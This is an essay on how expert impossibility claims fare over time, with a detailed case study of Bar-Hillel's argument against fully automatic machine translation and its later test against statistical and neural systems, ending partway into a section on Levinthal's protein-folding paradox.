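# The track record of expert impossibility claims in biotechnology and computing

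## What an impossibility claim says and how to check it

An impossibility claim is a statement by someone with relevant expertise that nobody can build a certain technology, or that nobody will in the foreseeable future. An endorsement is a statement by such an expert that the technology is achievable, usually by a stated time. People who plan around machines or medicines that do not exist yet often have little evidence besides such statements.

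The best-known rule about expert impossibility claims comes from the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), his attempt to find the outer limits of technology: "When a distinguished but elderly scientist states that something is possible ..." The 1962 edition called this "Clarke's Law", and a later revision made it the first of three, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. The word "elderly" was partly a joke, since Clarke said it meant over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics.

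Clarke collected failed predictions, many about aircraft and rockets, and sorted them by cause. One cause is a "failure of nerve", in which an expert has all the relevant facts but will not follow them to their conclusion. His main example is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. At about the time the Wright brothers were mounting a petrol engine on wings, Newcomb declared that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. The website Fabius Maximus reprinted the chapter containing this example in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017).

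In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the available facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's examples, in the companion chapter, *Arthur C. Clarke*, include the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemistry of the heavenly bodies. Astronomers later did so with the spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to work out the structure of the atom, mocked people who hoped to harness its energy, but physicists started the first chain reaction five years after his death.

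Clarke's law is a flawed guide to forecasting because he selected predictions that had failed, as most lists of famous wrong predictions do. Isaac Asimov, a fellow science-fiction writer, qualified the law in 1977, saying that when the lay public fervently supports an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

The two halves of Clarke's law also face different tests. A reader's comment on *AI prediction case study 2*, a LessWrong essay, points out that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. One working machine refutes the claim that nobody will ever build it, but nothing can refute the claim that somebody will build it one day. A scientist who says "possible" without giving a date can therefore hardly be proved wrong, while one who says "impossible" can hardly be proved right. Clarke was open about leaving dates out. In his introduction, which *Quotes* (2025)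 reproduces from the 1999 edition, he wrote that his only concern was "with what, not with when". *The track record of futurists seems fine* reports that the research group Arb scored the forecasts in Clarke's non-fiction and found that about half came true, which is fewer than his law might suggest.

### The five parts of a claim

To check an impossibility claim, a reader needs to know who made it, what expertise they have, which technology they mean, what standard a result has to meet, what period the claim covers, and what reason they give.

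Expertise in one subject does not carry over to another. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that eminent physicists, mathematicians and chief executives will generally be no more accurate than anyone else about artificial intelligence. Newcomb, likewise, was an astronomer writing about aerodynamics. Because a famous name is hard to ignore, the paper suggests imagining that someone else had made the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether it seems more or less convincing.

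The technology an impossibility claim is about can be less obvious than it seems. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton dismissed "this foolish idea of shooting at the moon" because a gram of nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500 calories, while a gram of anything needs 15,180 to escape the Earth. Clarke thought Lunik II, the Soviet probe that reached the Moon in 1959, had refuted him. But Fabius Maximus says in an editor's note that Bickerton was discussing a giant cannon. If that is right, his conclusion still stands, because no gun has ever sent anything to the Moon.

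The quality bar is the standard a result must meet before the claim counts as refuted. Newcomb's bar was a "practical machine" that would fly a man "long distances". The Wrights' first flights in 1903, the longest under 300 metres, did not meet it, but later aircraft did. According to Clarke, Newcomb had by then set a new bar, conceding that flying machines might be marginally possible but maintaining that they could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

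The horizon is the period the claim covers, which may end on a given date, last for "the foreseeable future" or have no end. Vannevar Bush, who had run the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union flew a missile of that range twelve years later, in 1957, but "many years" is too vague to tell whether that was sooner than Bush predicted.

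The remaining part to check is the stated reason, which is the argument the speaker gives. We should judge it separately from the conclusion, for reasons that will be clearer after we have judged the conclusions.

### Four meanings of "impossible"

The same word can cover at least four different statements, and they need different evidence.

An in-principle claim is a claim that no method could ever work. For example, Armstrong and colleagues observe that the law of conservation of energy amounts to a prediction that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work. Anyone who makes an in-principle claim needs a law of nature or a proof to support it.

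"No known method works" is a much weaker claim because it describes only the state of the art at the time. Bush, for example, also testified that he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to build such a rocket. That may well have been true in 1945, but it didn't mean that nobody would find out by 1957, and a listener could easily have missed the difference. Newcomb included the word "known" in his claim and allowed that some wholly new discovery might change things, but he was still wrong because the Wrights succeeded without one.

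Someone who says "not in my lifetime" accepts that the thing is possible and disputes only the date. Clarke, for example, recalled in 1999 that he had no doubt people would land on the Moon but never expected to see it. In a novel he wrote in 1947, he set the landing in 1978, nine years after it happened.

Another kind of claim is that something would cost too much to be worthwhile. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, William H. Pickering, another American astronomer, wrote that even if one crossed the Atlantic with a passenger or two, the expense would be prohibitive to anyone who could not afford a yacht. It takes a cheap ticket to refute a claim like this, because a prototype could make the crossing and still be too expensive for most people.

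### Verdicts

A claim is *refuted* if somebody built the technology to the stated quality bar within the horizon. If nobody has, the claim is *holding so far*, or right if its end date has passed. A claim with no end date stays open until somebody builds the technology or proves whether it can be built.

Some claims are *true only under a strict reading*, meaning that they hold under the most demanding standard or the narrowest wording but fail under the ordinary one. Pickering's claim about aeroplane speed comes close to this. He reasoned that the power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed, so if 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour would take 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower. He concluded that there was no hope of racing a locomotive with "our present devices". This is defensible as a claim about the engines of that year. Most readers would have taken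 it as a claim about aeroplanes in general, which proved wrong when aeroplanes reached 400 miles an hour within Pickering's lifetime.

The last verdict is *too vague to score*, and it applies to a great many old forecasts. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can say how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as "reliable". By contrast, anyone can compare a 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 with the measurement. An earlier Open Philanthropy review describes how judges rated a hundred forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of professional futurism. They rated about 45% accurate and disagreed most over the vaguely worded ones, such as "new techniques for keeping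 physically fit".

Some vague claims can be made testable. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could refute, without exaggerating it to make it easier to refute or weakening it to protect it. They give the example of the mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This result still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it puts almost no limit on what anyone can build, even though it seems at first to rule out AI. They also insist on using the original wording, because people misremember their own failed predictions as having been right.

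### Why the reason gets its own score

Correct arithmetic can lead to a wrong conclusion when the assumptions are wrong. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. With the technology of the early 1960s, the true figure was roughly one ton. Clarke found no error in Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful flight path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel overcoming gravity at low altitude.

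Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, misled people with a correct calculation. In 1945 he worked out that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel, and he let the House of Lords infer that nobody could make practical use of one. An atomic bomb then weighed about five tons, so a rocket to carry one would weigh some 200 tons, against 14 for the German V-2. Soviet engineers built such a rocket anyway. Cherwell's unstated assumption about how much a government would be willing to spend was wrong.

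Bickerton's claim is the opposite case, at least if he meant a cannon. His conclusion has held for a century, but his argument is bad. The explosive does not have to escape the Earth with the projectile, so ten grams of it can propel one gram of payload.

Conclusions alone are a poor basis for deciding whose reasoning to trust about the next technology. Bickerton would rank above Cherwell if only their conclusions counted.

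### Calibration and the Brier score

Verdicts classify a claim as right or wrong, but experts are usually less than certain, and ordinary words are bad at conveying their degree of certainty. In 1951, Sherman Kent worked on intelligence estimates for the CIA, and his office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

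Kent then drew up a chart in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take six points. Many official scales have followed, and they still disagree. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares them and reports that the European Food Safety Authority keeps "almost certain" for 99% and above. "Impossible" is clearer, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which averages studies of how people read such words, puts it at 0% and "almost impossible" at 8%. The difference matters because someone who says "almost impossible" a dozen times can expect to be wrong about once.

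Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, so checking it takes a batch of forecasts. *Probability Turns Material*, in discussing the philosopher Karl Popper, notes that a sunny day does not refute meteorologists who gave a 99.9% chance of rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, presented a batch of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

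Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score. In its usual form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 1. Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its worst score is 2.

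Suppose that three experts judge the same ten technologies, and that engineers eventually build exactly one of them.

- Expert A calls all ten impossible, 0% each. Nine forecasts score 0 and one scores 1, for an average of 0.10.
- Expert B gives each of them 10%. Nine score 0.1² = 0.01 and one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.09.
- Expert C gives 50% to the one that arrives and 5% to each of the others. The average is (0.25 + 9 × 0.0025) / 10, or about 0.03.

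B is perfectly calibrated but barely beats A, because B can't tell which technologies will arrive. C does much better because it can distinguish those that will arrive from those that won't. Brier warned that a forecaster who hopes to beat the scoring system with only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself", and A gains nothing by forecasting zero every time.

Most historical claims can't be scored this way because the experts who made them never gave a probability. Scores on different questions are also hard to compare. Open Philanthropy notes that someone who forecasts sport or weather may score better than someone who forecasts new social movements just because the questions are easier.

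### A worked example

In this invented example, a professor of food chemistry who builds laboratory sensors writes in 1985: "No machine will grade wine as well as a trained taster this century, because flavour depends on hundreds of compounds and no instrument can measure them all."

The speaker is talking about her own field. The technology is a machine that grades wine, the quality bar is "as well as a trained taster", and the horizon is the end of 2000. Her stated reason concerns what instruments can measure. She sets a date and is talking about the kind of instruments she knows, so this is not an in-principle claim, despite its confident tone.

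In 1994 a company demonstrates a machine that agrees with a panel of tasters as often as the tasters agree with one another, but only on red wines from a single region. No machine does this for wine in general until 2007. In this invented example most tasters specialise in one region, so the 1994 machine meets the standard on the ordinary reading of "a trained taster". The professor's claim is true only on a strict reading, where a trained taster must be able to judge any wine.

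Slightly different wording would have changed that:

| Quality bar in the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "as well as a taster who specialises in one region's reds" | Refuted in 1994 |
| "as well as a taster who can judge any wine" | Right: the date passed first |
| "with a real feeling for wine" | Too vague to score |

The horizon matters too. With "ever" in place of "this century", even the claim about any wine fails in 2007.

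Her reason holds up poorly on every reading. She was right that flavour depends on hundreds of compounds, but she wrongly assumed that a grader has to measure all of them. The 1994 machine measured about forty, which was enough. Her assumption would have been wrong even if the machine had never appeared.

Suppose she had put the chance of such a machine at 5%. Under the one-region bar, her Brier score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible. Under the any-wine bar, it is 0.05² = 0.0025, close to perfect. A scorer who already knows about the 1994 machine could therefore choose the bar to give her a very bad score or a very good one. To prevent this, the scorer has to set the bar from her 1985 wording before looking up what happened.

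## Machine translation and the argument from missing world knowledge

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate text between human languages, drew one of the most carefully argued impossibility claims in computing. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote that computers would not translate as well as qualified people unless a human editor corrected the result. He set a standard of quality, gave a reason and offered a six-word sentence that he thought no computer could handle. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, a survey of some twenty research groups, Bar-Hillel (1960) mentions that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation.

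### Early hopes

The idea he attacked goes back to a memorandum that Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent to about two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. Weaver compared a machine that translates word by word to a reader looking at a page through a hole one word wide, who can't tell which meaning of an ambiguous word the author intended. Weaver proposed widening the hole to show N words on either side, so that if N is large enough, the meaning of the central word becomes clear.

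Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested how large N had to be and found that people did about as well with two words on either side as with the whole sentence. This was encouraging because even a small computer could check a few neighbouring words.

On 7 January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM gave the first public demonstration of machine translation. An IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. The rules were mostly for swapping word order and for choosing between two English equivalents by checking a neighbouring word. The organisers had picked sentences that fit the vocabulary and the rules, so the machine was never tested on a construction they had not prepared for. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that within five years, perhaps three, machines might be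 translating several languages in important fields.

Bar-Hillel estimated that worldwide spending on machine translation research rose from about $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958, when the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time. He thought the 1954 demonstration had probably also stirred the Soviet government's interest. A conference in Moscow in May 1958 drew 347 people from 79 institutions.

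He spent October and November of that year visiting most of the American groups, and he came away thinking that early success had misled them, because the many problems they had solved quickly were the easy ones. One Georgetown group claimed to have a fully automatic method for translating Russian chemistry papers. At a recent demonstration, its members had prepared most of the text in advance, and when they gave the machine a passage they had only partly prepared, some of the output was ungrammatical.

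### The box and the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), an appendix to the survey, presents the argument through a short passage about a boy called John. He looks for his toy box and finds it, and the passage continues: "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. Every competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing a choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

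He explains that the reader knows toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, so a toy box can be in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Neither the sentence nor the rest of the passage mentions these sizes, so a program that reads the whole paragraph, or even a whole book, may still lack the fact it needs.

In reply to Weaver, Bar-Hillel granted that enough context makes a word unambiguous, but only "for intelligent readers", who also draw on their own knowledge. Weaver had tacitly assumed that the same would be true of a computer. Kaplan's result has the same weakness, because his subjects were people.

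Some researchers hoped to settle the meanings of ambiguous words with a thesaurus, which would link "pen" to "inkstand" and so choose the writing tool. That choice is right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words but uses "pen" to mean an enclosure.

When Bar-Hillel put the argument to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make such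 inferences too, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones at the right moment.

He didn't claim that such sentences were common, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes turned up, anyone who promised work as good as a qualified translator's would have to employ an editor.

Bar-Hillel said that researchers who thought they had nearly solved machine translation were committing the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from other linguists. A twenty-word Russian sentence in which many words have more than one possible English rendering can have tens of thousands of possible combinations. A good program might settle sixteen of the words and leave four with three renderings each, or 81 combinations. Those four are the hardest words in the sentence, and a random guess gets all of them right only once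 in 81 tries, even though the program seems to have done over 99% of the work. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and thought a few per cent would never be done.

### How much he ruled out

Bar-Hillel's claim varies in strength within the paper. He begins the appendix by calling fully automatic, high-quality translation a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future", and then says that no imaginable program could resolve the ambiguity in his sentence. In the main survey he writes that the goal is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", but his conclusion says only that "at present" nobody knows how to build a machine with the necessary knowledge. His evidence supports only this last claim about the state of the art, because he had shown that the programs of 1960 lacked such knowledge but had not proved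 that all programs must.

Bar-Hillel made an exception for machines that could learn. He did not believe that a machine unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate consistently well, and his conclusion adds that he has left speculation about learning machines aside. The appendix, which became much better known, doesn't contain this qualification.

He defined high quality more clearly, as the work of "an average qualified translator". He pointed out that such a person makes mistakes, that a machine will avoid some of them, and that he was "comparing averages only". This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which argues that a machine needs an editor if it fails on even an occasional sentence. A machine can fail on some sentences that people get right and still do better on average.

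Bar-Hillel supported machine translation as a partnership in which a computer does what it can and a human editor does the rest. He wanted the computer to offer the editor several renderings whenever it couldn't decide between them. He warned against the popular alternative of always printing the most likely rendering, which would be right perhaps 95% of the time. Readers would have little chance of spotting the errors because the text would read so smoothly. He also doubted the value of collecting statistics about language, and thought it wasteful to derive grammar from large bodies of text when good grammar books existed.

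He also endorsed the use of computers in translation. He wrote that, with a concentrated effort, translation centres could be using them at competitive cost within three to five years, after a short period of subsidy.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies that paid for much of this research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. One member was Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had shown Bar-Hillel his unpublished reports on the Soviet groups. The committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

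The committee compared machine translation with what the government could already buy. For the main experiment, the psychologist John B. Carroll took three human and three machine translations of the same Russian scientific text. Raters scored individual sentences for how intelligible they were and how faithfully they conveyed the original's information, and the human translations did better on both. The committee found that people could decipher most unedited machine output but that it made "slow and painful reading". Editing didn't help as much as Bar-Hillel had hoped. In one trial, eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. The committee also found no shortage of translators.

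It judged machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive. By those figures, Bar-Hillel's endorsement had also failed, since his three to five years had passed and machine-aided translation still couldn't compete on cost.

The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human editing. This claim is more modest than Bar-Hillel's, because the committee did not call the goal impossible or rely on a proof that computers must lack knowledge of the world. It still recommended government funding for computational linguistics as a science and for practical aids to translators, such as automatic glossaries. It also observed that the 1954 demonstration produced better English than systems did ten years later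 on ordinary scientific papers, and called the early results on selected text "deceptively encouraging".

The government had spent about $20 million on the field. After the report, most American funding ended, and for more than a decade few American groups worked on the problem. Work continued elsewhere, and some of it was useful. The US Air Force adopted a system called Systran in 1970 to get the gist of Russian documents, and from 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather forecasts, which rarely contain ambiguities that require world knowledge to resolve.

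John Hutchins, the main historian of machine translation, criticised the committee in *ALPAC: The (In)famous Report* (1996). He argued that it had considered only American scientists and government agencies, who mostly wanted Russian translated into English, and had overlooked the needs of international commerce. But he conceded that its scepticism was fair at the time, because the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money. That seems right, since the committee had tested the systems it was judging and concluded little beyond what it had measured.

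### An encyclopedia that nobody wrote

One way to answer Bar-Hillel was to write the encyclopedia. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Decades of work and millions of entries did not produce a competitive translation system, much as Bar-Hillel would have expected.

The methods that succeeded began with the statistics he distrusted. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* in 1990. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how often each word or phrase corresponds to another. To translate an English sentence into French, a system of this kind looks for the French sentence with the highest value of

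P(French sentence) × P(English sentence | French sentence)

The first factor is the probability of that sentence occurring in French, and the second is the probability that the English sentence would be its translation.

"The box was in the pen" shows how this could go wrong. In French a writing pen is a *stylo* and a playpen is a *parc*, a word that usually means a park. Suppose, to invent some figures, that translators render *stylo* as "pen" 60% of the time and *parc* as "pen" 2% of the time. The second factor then favours *stylo* by 30 to 1, so the system will correctly choose *parc* only if the first factor favours a box in a *parc* by more than that. But early systems estimated the first factor from runs of about three words. The word for "box" was too far from *stylo* to affect the estimate, and *dans le stylo* is ordinary French because pens contain ink.

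From about 2014, researchers replaced these tables of counts with neural networks. Such a network represents each word as a list of numbers, then repeatedly recalculates the list by mixing in the lists for other words in the passage. "Pen" in a passage about a toy box therefore gets different numbers from "pen" in a passage about a letter. During training, a program adjusts the network a little at a time so that it gives a higher probability to the words that human translators chose.

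A large language model learns to predict the next word through similar training on a much larger body of text, most of which has nothing to do with translation. Nobody enters the fact that playpens are larger than toy boxes, but people write about toddlers climbing out of pens and about pens in shirt pockets. A model predicts such text better if its numbers somehow reflect the sizes of things, so training pushes the numbers in that direction.

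Bar-Hillel was right that the surrounding passage doesn't contain the missing fact, but the models learned it from other passages. The infinite number of facts was not an obstacle because, by his own reasoning, a system that can infer that eight chairs are more than five does not need to store that fact.

This took a long time to work. In *The Box is in the Pen* (2020), Jie He and colleagues tested neural translation systems on 1,200 items in which the correct English for a Chinese sentence depends on common sense. Each item had one right and one wrong translation, and the systems assigned the right one a higher probability at most 60.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Sixty years after Bar-Hillel's paper, systems trained mainly on translations still had much of the weakness he described.

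Current large language models translate his own sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence because it is probably the most discussed sentence in the field, and their training data includes that discussion. Tests on new text provide stronger evidence.

### Comparing machines with translators

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft made the first prominent claim that a machine had matched human translators, reporting "human parity" on Chinese-to-English news. Bilingual judges had scored the system's sentences about as highly as those of professional translators.

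Critics soon found problems with the test. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human version. A sentence can look fine alone and still clash with the one before it. Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that about half the Chinese test material had been translated from English, which made it easier to turn back into English. When they used only text first written in Chinese and asked professional translators to judge, the translators rated the human translations higher.

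Later tests resolved these objections. WMT, an annual conference that began as a workshop in 2006, runs the field's main competition, in which human judges impartially rate machine translations alongside a human one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes a test in which every source text was an original rather than a translation, and systems received whole documents. The organisers also used a model that estimates translation difficulty to choose harder news, speech and social media texts. Professional annotators then marked the errors in the translations.

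The human translation finished in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs. The top group contains the translations that the judges' scores can't reliably separate from the best one, so in the other nine pairs at least one machine scored reliably higher than the human translator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in 14 pairs. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) had reported the human translation in the top group for seven of 11 pairs.

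Literary text was the easiest kind to translate in the 2025 test, but the English literary sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, so the result is weak evidence about machine translation of serious novels. Speech was the hardest, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. In separate test suites, even the best systems made mistakes with non-standard writing, specialised terms and grammatical gender.

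Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, traced the change over several years using WMT campaigns in which annotators mark each error and its severity. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second from Japanese to Chinese and eighth from English to Spanish, while the two human versions from English to German came sixth and ninth among 19 entries. These rankings look worse for the humans than the official 2024 count, partly because a translation can come second and still belong to the top group.

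These human translations may be poor. Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the translated segments, depending on the language pair, and in one 2023 campaign the human translation came twelfth out of 16. A first-rate translator with plenty of time might well beat the machines. But Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, and translations that a conference commissions for its tests are a fair sample of such translators' work.

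More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations were more accurate than the human one, although the overall ranking of systems changed with the evaluation method.

For its 2026 competition, WMT planned to have human judges directly compare translations of the same text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) scored the entries with an automatic metric. Human translators working from scratch ranked 13.3 on average, behind systems such as GPT-5.5. Human translators who edited a draft ranked 1.3 on average, the best of any entry.

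The 2026 ranking is based only on automatic scores. In 2025, automatic scores put one system first in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. If people confirm the 2026 ranking, the best translator at present is a machine working with an editor, as Bar-Hillel recommended, and an unaided person is worse than many machines.

### Two new nurses

Averages can hide the kind of failure Bar-Hillel described. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) looked for it with the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of 3,456 examples in 109 languages that hundreds of volunteers submitted between May and September 2026.

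A contributor writes a text and a correct translation, and the website shows how up to ten systems translate the text. The contributor then writes one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy, and a language model checks every translation against them. An example enters the benchmark only if the human translation passes and at most two of the machine translations do. A second contributor who knows both languages checks that an expert translator could get the example right from the same input.

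One example for translation into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for nurse, *sestra*, is feminine. Men hold men's records, so these nurses are men and the translator needs another word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word. This closely resembles the box in the pen example, since the reader has to apply a fact that is too obvious to mention.

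Other cases depend on customs. A Korean shopkeeper may politely call an elderly customer "grandmother", and most systems translate this as if she were the shopkeeper's own grandmother. Most systems also translate the Italian for "How do you say *formaggio* in English?" as "How do you say cheese in English?", so the translated question already contains its answer.

On a set of 911 especially hard text examples, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 37% to 44%, depending on which model did the checking. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% to 36% and Google Translate 1% to 4%. Systems that the contributors never saw also did badly, so the examples are not hard only for particular models.

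These scores do not measure how often machine translation fails in normal use, because the volunteers kept only texts on which most systems had failed. A similar selection effect applies to the human score of 90% or more, since an example could enter the collection only if its human translation passed. Zouhar and colleagues state that the benchmark is a stress test, not an estimate of typical quality.

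They also asked 22 bilingual people to rate a sample of the translations out of 100. Before reading the rules, the raters gave the human translations 81 and Gemini's 77. After reading them, they gave 91 and 68. Contributors had picked the sentences to defeat machines, yet the raters hardly noticed the difference until someone pointed out the error. Some of them may have thought the errors minor, but the result also fits Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth text with mistakes that readers can't see.

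In another experiment, the researchers put the rules in the instructions to several models, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because a rule may give the answer, for instance that *babka* here means a pastry. But when the models first wrote their own rules, the rate reached only 13.0%. The models probably had the information that men hold men's records but didn't apply it, because nothing in the sentence marked "nurses" as a difficulty. Bar-Hillel had raised this problem too, writing that nobody knew how to build a machine with the knowledge, or how to write programs that would ensure its "intelligent use".

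A few failures have a simpler cause, which is a lack of training text. When asked to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a Tanzanian language, into Arabic, one model declined and another produced "Who are you?" Models are trained on very little Sandawe. Machines still translate many of the world's languages less well than a qualified translator does, but mainly because they have too little text to learn from.

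### Scoring the claim

The verdict depends on which of Bar-Hillel's wordings we take.

| The claim in 1960 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No imaginable program can tell which "pen" is meant | Refuted |
| No machine will match an average qualified translator in the foreseeable future | Right, if that means a few decades |
| No machine will ever match an average qualified translator, comparing averages | Refuted for several language pairs by 2024 |
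| Machines will always fail on some sentences that a good translator gets right | Holding so far |

The third row deserves the most weight because it uses the standard he defined and the time frame he stated most firmly. It covers only some languages and kinds of text, but he had said that success was not possible, "not even for scientific texts", so a few clear cases are enough to contradict him. The last row is true only if "high quality" is read strictly, and he rejected that reading when he said he was comparing averages.

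The second row mattered most to anyone deciding in 1960 whether to pay for a translating machine, and his advice on it was good. Dostert's forecast of three to five years was too short by about half a century.

Bar-Hillel's reason was only partly sound. He was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, and the case of the nurses suggests that it still does. He was also right that no machine of his day had such knowledge. But it didn't follow that good machine translation was "altogether" unattainable. He assumed that a person would have to put the knowledge into the machine, and he showed convincingly that nobody could write it all down. He didn't show that a machine could not pick it up from text, and he had set aside the learning machines that eventually did so.

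## Protein structure and the argument from too many possibilities

Bar-Hillel thought that a translating machine would need more facts than anyone could write down. Biologists met a similar argument about proteins. A protein could take so many shapes that a computer would never finish if it had to try every one to find the right one.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. A cell assembles the chain in the order a gene specifies, and the chain folds into a compact three-dimensional shape, often within seconds. The protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in that shape. Structure largely determines what a protein does, so researchers who know the structure can, for example, look for a drug that fits into one of the protein's crevices.

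Measuring a protein's structure in the laboratory can take years, and sometimes it fails. Reading its sequence, the order of its amino acids, is much easier. By 2020 public databases held about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures. In principle the sequence should be enough to predict the structure. Christian Anfinsen and others had shown by the early 1960s that some proteins unfolded in a test tube fold back into the same working shape without help.

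People have used "the protein folding problem" to mean at least three different tasks: predicting a protein's final shape from its sequence, explaining how the chain reaches that shape, and designing a new sequence that will fold into a chosen shape or do a chosen job. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others, and several disputes about who was right come from confusing them.

### Levinthal's calculation

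The large number comes from Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist at MIT. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give the usual textbook version. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds between them. If each bond can be in three states, the number of possible shapes is

3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47

A protein that tried 10^13 shapes a second, or about 3 × 10^20 a year, would need some 10^27 years to try every possible shape. The universe is about 10^10 years old, yet real proteins fold in seconds or less.

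Levinthal's own count was much larger, at 10^300 possible shapes for a protein of 150 amino acids. He gave it in *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), the notes of a talk he gave in Illinois, and estimated that a protein that folds in a few seconds could try at most about 10^8 shapes on the way.

Levinthal concluded that nearby amino acids quickly form small stable structures that guide the rest of the folding, so a protein does not search through its possible shapes at random. He therefore thought the final shape only had to be stable enough to last. It did not need to have the lowest possible energy, although most biochemists assumed it did.

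His laboratory evidence came from a bacterial enzyme that refolded best at 37°C but, once folded, survived up to 90°C. Some mutant versions formed only at lower temperatures but were just as heat-resistant afterwards. This suggested that the folding pathway mattered as well as the stability of the final structure. Closer study showed that the slow step was the joining of two folded chains, so the experiment was better evidence about how proteins assemble than about how a single chain folds.

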